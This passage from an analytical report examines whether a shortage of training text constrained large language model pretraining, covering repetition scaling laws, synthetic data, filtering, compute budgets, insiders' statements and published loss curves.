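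### Shortages inside a large total

Meta gives the approximate make-up of its final mixture. The token counts below are those shares of the flagship's 15.6 trillion.

| Kind of text | Share | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 50% | 7.8 trillion |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 25% | 3.9 trillion |
| Code | 17% | 2.7 trillion |
| Languages other than English | 8% | 1.2 trillion |

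The web doesn't contain these kinds of text in these proportions. Meta built a classifier to sort web pages by topic and cut back topics that the web has too much of, such as arts and entertainment. Whether Meta was short of text depends on the kind of text, because in the same run it discarded usable pages about entertainment and increased the share of mathematics.

A larger run makes this worse. Suppose Meta had found 1 trillion unique tokens of mathematics and reasoning (an invented figure). Its flagship would have gone through them about four times. A run with a hundred times the computation needs about ten times as much text at a constant ratio of tokens to parameters. With the same mixture, it would go through them about 39 times, even if the developer had enough general web pages to avoid repeating any. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists good code, mathematics,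 medical text and languages other than English as acutely scarce.

One kind of text can partly replace another. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, mixed Python code into English training text and found that it could double the effective number of tokens, even on tests of natural language alone. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites similar results for bilingual models, where good text in one language partly made up for a lack of text in the other. A developer short of English prose could therefore add code, but it's less clear what could replace mathematical text for a model that has to do mathematics.

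### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues also did the standard work on repetition, which first appeared in 2023. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. For a fixed amount of computation, training for up to four epochs on the same data gave almost the same loss as training on an equal number of new tokens. Beyond that, repetition quickly became less useful, and at around 40 epochs another pass gave no benefit.

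They described this by replacing D in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller number, the effective tokens:

effective tokens = U × [1 + r* × (1 − e^(−r/r*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, and r is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs. The constant r* sets how fast repeated text loses its value. Each pass is worth less than the one before by a fraction of roughly 1/r*. The number of effective tokens can't exceed U × (1 + r*), however long training goes on.

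The value of r* depends on the data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) reports 7.75 from its own runs on filtered web text and 23.8 from refitting the formula to the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues.

Take a developer with 5 trillion unique tokens that trains for three epochs, so r is 2 and the model processes 15 trillion tokens. With r* = 7.75,

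5 trillion × [1 + 7.75 × (1 − e^(−2/7.75))] ≈ 13.8 trillion

The same calculation for other numbers of epochs gives:

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective tokens (r* = 7.75) | Effective tokens (r* = 23.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 trillion | 5 trillion | 5 trillion |
| 3 | 15 trillion | 13.8 trillion | 14.6 trillion |
| 4 | 20 trillion | 17.4 trillion | 19.1 trillion |
| 10 | 50 trillion | 32 trillion | 42 trillion |
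| 40 | 200 trillion | 44 trillion | 101 trillion |
| No limit | No limit | 44 trillion | 124 trillion |

Under the refitted Chinchilla law, training on 15 trillion tokens instead of 13.8 trillion lowers the loss by about 0.001. A model trained three times on 5 trillion tokens would be almost as good as one trained once on 15 trillion, so an outsider couldn't tell from the token count or the model's quality which the developer had done.

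This also weakens the case for a shortage. The recommended training length for the flagship under Meta's scaling law was 16.55 trillion tokens, and on these figures a developer with only 5 trillion could have reached that by training on them for about four epochs. Anyone who argues that text limited a run of that size in 2024 has to explain why the developer didn't repeat the text it had.

### Why small models tolerate more repetition

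The effective-data formula has a serious flaw because it assumes that more repetition never raises the loss. In practice it can, because a model overfits text that it sees too often. In Chai and Xiong's experiments (*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, 2026), about a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss than the single pass.

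Lovelace and colleagues therefore went back to counting every processed token in full and added a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is

P × r × N/U

They put the constant P at 0.023 for ordinary training. This version explained 95% of the variation in loss among their repeated runs, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula and over 99% for a version with four fitted constants.

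The N in the penalty matters most here, because a larger model incurs a larger penalty for the same text and number of repeats. The next table applies both versions to 5 trillion unique tokens and three epochs.

| Version of the penalty | Added loss, 8 billion parameters | Added loss, 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One fitted constant | 0.00007 | 0.004 |
| Four fitted constants | 0.0003 | 0.06 |

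The numbers for the flagship are guesses, since Lovelace and colleagues fitted their law to models with no more than about a billion parameters, and the penalties from its two versions differ by a factor of 16. The lower penalty is about half the size of the gain the flagship would get from doubling its text, while the higher one would make repetition a poor remedy for a flagship short of text. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the penalty is negligible under either version.

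Chai and Xiong measured the same tendency directly. They trained models of different sizes on the same billion unique tokens of web text. Loss was lowest at about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and at about 4 for one with 2 billion.

But a large model can repeat its text about as often as a small one if it has proportionally more of it. When Chai and Xiong gave each model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs for web text stayed close to four from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. In a family like Llama 3, the larger models don't get proportionally more text, because Meta used one corpus for every size. If nearly all of the tokens were distinct, the small model had about 1,875 unique tokens per parameter and the flagship had 39.

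They also give a rule for when repeated tokens fall to half the value of new ones, on average:

critical number of epochs ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

This comes to between six and seven epochs at the flagship's ratio of tokens to parameters. It comes to about 16 at the small model's ratio, although Chai and Xiong measured nothing above 300 tokens per parameter. A developer with little distinct text could therefore have overtrained a small model by repeating that text, with much less harm than the same repetition would do to a flagship.

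Larger models may also gain more from new text, contrary to the Chinchilla formula. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 100 to 400 million unique tokens. They found that having less unique text hurt larger models more. Their models had far less text per parameter than any Llama 3 model, so the effect could be much weaker at Meta's ratios. Still, the result suggests that small models are poorly suited to revealing a shortage of text.

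Developers rarely repeat a whole corpus equally, so the harm from repetition also depends on which text they repeat and how. When Chai and Xiong drew half of a model's training tokens from a subset that appeared twice, the loss hardly changed. When the subset appeared eight times, the harm was clear at every model size, though it was a fifth to a third smaller for the largest model than for the smallest when both had 20 training tokens per parameter. Repeating each portion many times in a row was much worse than returning to it once per epoch.

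Repetition worked less well for code than for web text. At 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, training for 12 epochs still gave better results than one epoch on web text, but clearly worse results on code. A developer who runs short of code first can't make up the shortage by repeating it as many times as web text.

### More computation instead of more text

Muennighoff and colleagues recommended that a developer short of text train a small model for many epochs, which might seem reasonable if larger models overfit faster. Lovelace and colleagues instead recommend putting extra computation into a larger model once a few passes have taught the model most of what the text offers, because the overfitting from another pass would outweigh its benefit.

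They traced the disagreement to the Chinchilla constants that Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from other people's experiments. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among the runs without repetition, where the Chinchilla law should work well. When the constants are fitted to the right runs, the older formula also favours larger models.

A direct test supports them. Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that each law recommended for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

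| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, treating repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Better training methods change how much repetition a model can take. One of them is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step and so makes memorising harder. In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how good a model they could train with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of web text. For their largest models, the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual setting. Stronger weight decay raised the best number of epochs, or passes through the data, from 4 to 8 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 8 to 16 for a 150-million-parameter model.

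Lovelace and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. The increase also made training on new text less efficient, so developers with enough text have a reason to avoid it.

Kim and colleagues went further by training several models separately and averaging their predictions, which is called ensembling. Their ordinary method would have needed 3.75 times as much text to match the loss of an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models. They estimate that this figure would rise to 5.17 with an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but they kept 83% of the improvement in a single 300-million-parameter model by training it on text generated by an ensemble of eight models of that size.

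Two later papers built on this. Xu and colleagues trained models on each passage twice, once as written and once with random tokens hidden, and estimate that this is worth about 1.3 times as much unique text. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, showed that under the law of Lovelace and colleagues, a developer with a small fixed dataset eventually reaches a point where more computation makes even the best available model worse. They attribute this to keeping weight decay and learning rate the same for every model size and number of epochs. On 100 million tokens, the lowest loss with the older recipe was 3.35. By adjusting those settings and adding ensembles, they reduced the loss to below 3.20, and it was still falling at the largest budget they tried.

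These gains are large, but they come from tiny datasets. Kim and colleagues mostly used 200 million tokens, about 1/75,000 of Llama 3's corpus, and never more than 1.6 billion. The results could be better at scale, since *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reports that a larger dataset can go through more epochs before repetition loses its value. Most of this work appeared in 2026, so it couldn't have helped with a shortage in 2023 or 2024 unless frontier companies had already worked out the same methods privately.

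### Text written by models

Instead of repeating text, a developer can have a model write more, as Alibaba did on a very large scale for Qwen3. Its earlier models extracted hard-to-reach human writing from PDF files, and they also wrote textbooks, questions and code themselves. If a model writes a textbook chapter by rewording an existing document, much of the information in the new tokens is already in the original, so training on them may help little more than a second pass through that document.

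Alibaba was evidently short of some kinds of text, since it used its models to generate kinds that are less common on the web. That doesn't show it was short of text overall, because a company with plenty of ordinary web text would have had reason to do the same. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, compared web text, model-rewritten text, and mixtures of the two. The mixtures did better than either alone, although the best proportions changed with the amount of computation.

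Generating text also takes little computation compared with training. A model with 72 billion parameters, the size of Alibaba's previous flagship, needs about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. That is 3% of the computation for training the largest Qwen3 model, although generation uses processors less efficiently. Alibaba could therefore have found it worthwhile even without a severe shortage of text.

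Machine-written text is particularly useful for small models because a better model can write it. During Llama 3's post-training, Meta found that its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved significantly when trained on text from a larger, more capable model. Training the 405-billion-parameter flagship on its own output didn't help and could make it worse. For programming, Meta got around this by running the code the flagship wrote and using the results to separate working answers from broken ones. Running the code adds information the model didn't have, but this method only works for tasks that a computer can check.

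Meta's result with its flagship may not hold generally. Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on that text together with the original 200 million tokens. The new model beat the old one. But they were severely short of text and trained the new model from scratch, whereas Meta was adding a final stage to a finished flagship.

Distillation, as used for Gemma 2, is another way to get more out of human text. Normally a model learns from each position only which token came next. In distillation, a larger model also supplies the probability of every other token, so the small model gets more information from the same passage. Google would have had reason to get more out of each pass with any amount of text, so its remark about the number of available tokens does not necessarily indicate a shortage.

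Distillation can't help the largest model in the same way, because there is no larger model to learn from. The ensemble experiment suggests that a developer could instead distill several flagship models into one, but the developer would first have to pay to train them all. Both machine-written text and distillation therefore relieve a text shortage most easily for small models.

### Better filters and the supply of usable text

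The size of a corpus also depends on how strictly its developer filters it. Suppose that loose filters leave 20 trillion tokens and strict ones leave the best 5 trillion. Four passes through the strict set are worth 17 to 19 trillion tokens by the effective-data formula. If the better text makes up for that loss of 5 to 13%, the developer should filter strictly and repeat, even though this leaves 15 trillion usable tokens unused. Lovelace and colleagues note that the makers of leading models now filter aggressively and repeat selected parts of their data. They take this as a sign that good data has become the bottleneck, but it could also be a sign of how much developers gain from being selective.

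Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated the size of that gain. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published method for building and training a model and a public dataset. They trained models using combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for six years of better models.

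The 2019 dataset had about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers were starting from crawls of the whole web and training classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant, twelve times the computation is enough to train a model about 3.5 times as large on about 3.5 times as much text. Better selection can therefore partly substitute for a much larger collection.

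Llama 3's flagship took nearly four million times as much computation as these experiments, and Patel and Han suspect that curation matters less for large models. They reason that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can absorb almost anything that might be useful. They also warn that very strict filtering would require training a large model on the same text dozens of times, which would do more harm than using a bigger, messier dataset. Alibaba did the opposite with Qwen2, training only the smallest model on the loosely filtered text, though partly to save computation.

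Ardalani and colleagues give more reason for caution about small tests. They trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of the same web crawl, and the version that worked best at one scale often lost its lead at another. Removing exact duplicates left 83% of the text, yet in their projections it cut the computation needed to reach a given loss a hundredfold. It is probably best not to rely on that figure, because it extrapolates fitted curves well beyond the experiments. When they extended the curves to the amount of computation used to train Llama 3's flagship model, the best number of training tokens differed by up to a factor of 13 between filtered versions of the crawl. Filtering therefore changes how much text a training run needs as well as how much is available.

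The supply of usable text therefore depends on the tools available at the time. A page that a developer's filters rejected in 2022, or that its software couldn't extract properly, may be good training text with the tools of 2025. Llama 3's corpus was seven or eight times as large as Llama 2's, and the web didn't grow that much in the nine months between the two releases. A company planning a large training run could have lacked enough good text at the time, even if another company collected enough a year later.

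## How much text the largest training runs needed

The amount of text a training run needs depends on its computing budget, C, and on how many tokens the developer uses for each parameter. Write r for that ratio. A model trained on D tokens then has N = D/r parameters, and putting this into C ≈ 6ND gives C ≈ 6D²/r, or

D = √(rC/6)

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of compute, for which the optimal amount of text is 11 trillion tokens under the 20-token rule and 16.55 trillion under Meta's own scaling law. Meta's corpus held roughly 15 trillion tokens, so the company had only about as much text as its largest run needed.

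The match is less precise than it looks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the law as

D = 0.29 × C^0.53

and with those constants the flagship needs only 10.5 trillion tokens. Rounding accounts for a good part of the difference. Over 25 powers of ten, an exponent of 0.535 instead of 0.53 already raises the answer to 14 trillion. So Meta was either slightly short of text or had about 40% more than it needed, depending on digits it didn't print.

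### Larger budgets

The next table applies the formula to the flagship's budget and to budgets ten and a hundred times as large. The column for Meta's law starts from 16.55 trillion tokens and grows in proportion to the budget raised to the power of 0.53. The last column uses the ratio at which Meta trained Llama 3 8B. All amounts are in trillions of tokens.

| Budget (FLOP) | 20 tokens per parameter | Meta's law | 100 tokens per parameter | 1,875 tokens per parameter |
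|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11 | 17 | 25 | 109 |
| 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 36 | 56 | 80 | 345 |
| 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 113 | 190 | 252 | 1,090 |

A run with ten times the flagship's computation needs 36 trillion tokens by the rule of thumb and 56 trillion by Meta's law. Both figures are well above what developers reported using in 2024, though possible in principle. Among the model families compared earlier, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 came closest that year, with up to 18 trillion tokens.

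The slowdown came after GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI used to increase compute about a hundredfold with each generation, and another such increase would have meant a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The two methods put the text needed for that run at 82 or 135 trillion tokens. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, which was ample for an 8-billion-parameter model and about right for Meta's flagship, would have covered between a ninth and a fifth of it.

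### What a shortfall would have cost

A developer with too little text can still use its whole compute budget by making the model larger. The refitted Chinchilla law can be used to estimate roughly how much this raises the model's loss.

| Budget (FLOP) | Training tokens | Parameters | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Meta's flagship) | 15.6 trillion | 405 billion | 1.892 |
| 3.8 × 10²⁶, enough text | 36 trillion | 1.8 trillion | 1.866 |
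| 3.8 × 10²⁶, limited text | 15 trillion | 4.2 trillion | 1.868 |
| 3.8 × 10²⁷, enough text | 113 trillion | 5.6 trillion | 1.850 |
| 3.8 × 10²⁷, limited text | 15 trillion | 42 trillion | 1.857 |

For the tenfold run, the shortage raises the loss by less than 0.002. That is as bad as losing about a sixth of the computation, which is hardly a reason to cancel the run. For the hundredfold run, it is as bad as losing two thirds. The harm is probably greater than these numbers suggest, since Xu and colleagues found that a lack of unique text hurts larger models more, and the formula is least reliable when a model has fewer tokens than parameters. But the numbers are for a single pass over the text, and repeating it a few times would close much of the gap for the tenfold run.

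The number of parameters looks like the bigger problem. With limited text, the tenfold run produces a model more than twice as large as it should be, so every request takes more than twice the computation. For a company that expects heavy use, the lack of text would mean higher serving costs.

Training with ten times the flagship's computation, and as many tokens as that requires, lowers the loss by only 0.026. Such a run could therefore have disappointed anyone who hoped for a dramatic improvement, even if there was no shortage of text.

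### A flagship trained like the small model

Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 1,875 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP it used for its flagship model would have trained a 58-billion-parameter model on 109 trillion tokens, seven times as much text as Meta had.

The refitted law predicts a loss of 1.919 for such a model, worse than the flagship's 1.892 but better than the 1.929 it predicts for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The model would also cost about a seventh as much per token to run as the flagship. Lower serving costs give developers a reason to build models like this one, but the supply of text limits their ability to do so.

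Overtraining at a frontier budget therefore runs short of text before other kinds of training do. The number of tokens needed grows with the square root of r times C, so the effects of a high ratio and a large budget multiply. Llama 3 8B, with an extreme ratio and a small budget, needed about 15 trillion tokens, as did the flagship, with an ordinary ratio and a large budget. A run with both an extreme ratio and a large budget would need far more text than either, and overtraining small models, however many, doesn't show that a developer could get that much.

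Patel and Han say that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained, because developers want to save computation during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks, with rewards for success) and when serving users. They don't give token counts, but at 10²⁶ FLOP, a 91-billion-parameter model overtrained 100 times would need about 183 trillion tokens. If the models are sparse, their best ratio of tokens to parameters may be well above 20, in which case "100 times overtrained" is less extreme than it sounds. But if Patel and Han are roughly right, the largest runs now need more text than any developer has reported owning, and repeated or machine-written text must supply much of it.

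### The stock of public text

Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 300 trillion tokens of public text includes an allowance for training on the same text more than once. According to Epoch AI's summary of the work, that allowance raised the estimate by a factor of two to five. Without it, the central figure is roughly 60 to 150 trillion distinct tokens of usable quality.

Epoch AI calculates that all of the effective stock would support a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The formula above gives about half that at 20 tokens per parameter, and Meta's law gives 9 × 10²⁷. Even the lowest figure is more than 200 times the computation used to train Meta's flagship. But if the stock is 100 trillion tokens, the bottom of the estimate's 90% interval, Meta's law allows a run of only 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The public internet would then have had too little text for a compute-optimal run with 100 times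 GPT-4's computation.

Epoch AI gives an overall 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for when developers will have used up the stock of text. It projected that this would happen in 2025 if developers overtrained models a hundredfold. That date has passed, and the largest reported datasets are still far smaller than the stock. Either nobody overtrains the largest models that heavily, or the companies that do so don't publish their dataset sizes.

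These figures describe the text that exists in public rather than the text any one company has ready to use, so a training run can be short of text years before the public supply runs short.

Epoch AI also suggested spending as a sign of a data shortage. In 2024 the leading companies spent far more on computation than on data, and Epoch AI expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. This is a reasonable test for a severe and lasting shortage, but it would not detect a milder one, because a company could respond by repeating text or generating more, both of which are cheap.

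### What insiders said

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until May 2024, told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data". He argued that pretraining in its familiar form would end because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. His view carries weight because he had known OpenAI's training plans until a few months earlier. But he was making a general point about where research should go next, he didn't name a run that had stopped for lack of text, and he had just founded a company to pursue something different.

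In the same weeks, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that a lack of good new text was part of the reason. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was hiring people to write software and solve mathematics problems for its models to learn from. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. The hiring fits a shortage of particular kinds of text, but it could not make up for a general shortage, because ten thousand people writing 3,000 words a day would need about a thousand years to produce a corpus the size of Llama 3's.

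OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and a few weeks later some of the people who trained it discussed the work in a video. Alex Paino said that OpenAI had been limited mainly by computation up to GPT-4, but that some kinds of data had become the limit with GPT-4.5. Daniel Selsam explained that computation was growing faster than data, so researchers would have to find ways for models to learn more from the same text. This is the best direct evidence that the supply of data has limited training, because it comes from named people describing their own frontier run.

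The arithmetic makes their account plausible. If GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much computation as GPT-4, which was OpenAI's old convention for half a generation, it needed 26 trillion tokens by the rule of thumb or 40 trillion by Meta's law. That is roughly two to three times what Meta had collected in early 2024. OpenAI may have had a better collection, but it could easily have run short of some kinds of text.

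Nobody at OpenAI said that more text would have changed the size of the run. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in May 2025 that low returns to further pretraining would explain the evidence as well as a shortage of text would. He has a point about most of the evidence. If ten times the computation produces a small drop in loss, one would expect both a disappointing model and a shift of money towards other kinds of training. The testimony of the GPT-4.5 team is harder to explain that way, since low returns wouldn't by themselves make anyone call data the limit. But the two explanations overlap, because a shortage of good text is one cause of low returns.

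Yann Dubois, who works on post-training at OpenAI, later gave some evidence against a hard limit. In a 2026 interview with Matt Turck, transcribed as The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, he said that developers had not quite reached the data wall, the point where they run out of text to train on. But he was speaking casually and doesn't run pretraining, and "not quite" suggests that the wall was close. His remark is also compatible with what his colleagues said a year earlier, because a company can be short of some kinds of data long before it has used up everything.

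### The loss of OpenAI's models

Until late 2026 outsiders had to judge frontier pretraining from remarks like these. Then Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released figures that companies normally keep secret. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the figures are the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. (OpenAI's name for the measure is log-perplexity.)

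OpenAI measured all of them on code from its own private codebase. Such a test is only useful if the model hasn't seen the answers. In *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on the team's video discussion, one speaker calls the codebase a very good test set because OpenAI knows it isn't public.

The figures below come from two summaries, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

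| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 |
| The model that began to produce major results in mathematics (2026) | about 0.76 |

Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it had still changed little by GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4. Loss then dropped. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. The first line falls by 0.022 a year. The second starts in February 2026 and falls by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. METR's range for this multiple is four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring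 till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

There are at least three problems with attributing the flat stretch to a shortage of text, even though it looks like what a shortage would produce.

The models in the flat stretch differed in size. If Erdil's estimates are right, GPT-4o had about a ninth of GPT-4's parameters, so OpenAI had found a way to reach the same loss with a much smaller model. OpenAI used this progress in pretraining to lower serving costs instead of the loss. Training the smaller model on more text is one likely way it matched GPT-4's loss, so the amount of text could have increased even while the loss stayed flat. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI did make larger, had a clearly lower loss.

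The measurements may also be inaccurate. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens each held 3% more code (an invented figure), a model of equal quality would have a loss about 3% higher, 0.94 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's loss of 0.903 would then hide an improvement as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact in the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that its held-out dataset is small.

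The flat stretch may also be specific to OpenAI. Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, and that Anthropic's has also fallen faster since then, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. Both companies draw on the same public internet, so if a lack of text had kept OpenAI's loss flat, we would expect some of the same effect at Anthropic. The comparison is imperfect because the two companies test on different data and Anthropic may have had more catching up to do, but the difference is hard to reconcile with an industry-wide shortage of text.

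### Why the loss fell in 2026

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum writer gw argues that the break came about simply because OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's curve. On gw's account, OpenAI could then use chips it already had for a quick series of larger runs. gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat and doesn't claim to know that it's true.

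If it is true, the bottleneck for those two years was getting large runs to work, but it doesn't explain why they didn't work. The cause could have been trouble with the training software, which would have nothing to do with text. But poor or repetitive data can also spoil a run, and the GPT-4.5 team was complaining about data in the middle of the period.

More of the same text and computation can't easily explain the drop. Under a scaling law like Chinchilla's, each tenfold increase in the computing budget lowers the loss by less than the one before, so the loss can suddenly start falling faster only if computation grows very quickly or the methods and data improve. OpenAI hasn't published enough to distinguish between these explanations. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the curve as confirming that pretraining never stopped improving, but would like to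 see the same losses plotted against training computation. Plotting them against the number of distinct tokens would be even more useful.

The drop rules out the strong claim that the supply of text had permanently capped pretraining around 2024. The loss fell by about 0.14 from GPT-4o to the model at 0.76, so the later model typically gives the right next token about 15% more probability. According to a summary by overfeed.news, OpenAI expects the loss to fall further, with new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 and possibly many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

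The curve can't establish whether text was a binding constraint from 2023 to 2025, because a company that was short of text in 2024 and learned to generate good text in 2025 would produce the same curve as one that had never been short. OpenAI's measurements also cover only code, which is the easiest kind of text to generate well because a computer can check whether a program works. Patel and Han leave open whether machine-written text can substitute for more text from the internet. They note that the leading companies obviously use a lot of it, but say their own experiments don't test the question.

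### Chips, memory and reinforcement learning

Text was only one possible limit on the size of training runs, and computing power probably limited the largest increase before text did. Meta trained its flagship model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 processors, each doing about 400 trillion operations a second. At that speed the run takes 67 days. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, about as large as clusters got in 2024, would need 110 days for ten times the computation. A successor to GPT-4 trained with a hundred times its computation would take the same cluster 19 months without interruption, so OpenAI couldn't have trained it on schedule, however much text it had.

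Memory limits the size of the model a company can serve. At two bytes per parameter, Meta's flagship model takes 810 gigabytes, while a server with eight H100 processors holds 640. The 4.2-trillion-parameter model in the table of shortfalls would take 8,400 gigabytes, so one copy would need at least 14 servers. Developers can compress models to save memory and use sparse models to reduce computation, but until bigger systems arrived, a company short of text couldn't easily compensate by adding parameters.

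Reinforcement learning gave companies a better use for their computation. Faisal reports that Kaplan supports this with OpenAI's own numbers. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but scores 137, below o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

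A manager who saw results like these in early 2025 would have moved processors from pretraining to reinforcement learning with any amount of text in store. This explanation doesn't need a shortage, and it accounts for why several companies made the same choice at about the same time. (It is less good for 2023 and early 2024, before reasoning models existed.)

Recent frontier models also need less text than is commonly assumed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), this total includes reinforcement learning. Nesov points out in a reply that the largest models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

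At 10²⁶ FLOP, a compute-optimal run needs 18 trillion tokens by the rule of thumb and 28 trillion by Meta's scaling law. Alibaba had 36 trillion by 2025, trillions of them machine-written. A company with a good collection could therefore train compute-optimally at this size without repeating much text. It would run short if it used the same computation to train a much smaller model. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, the run would need 129 trillion tokens.
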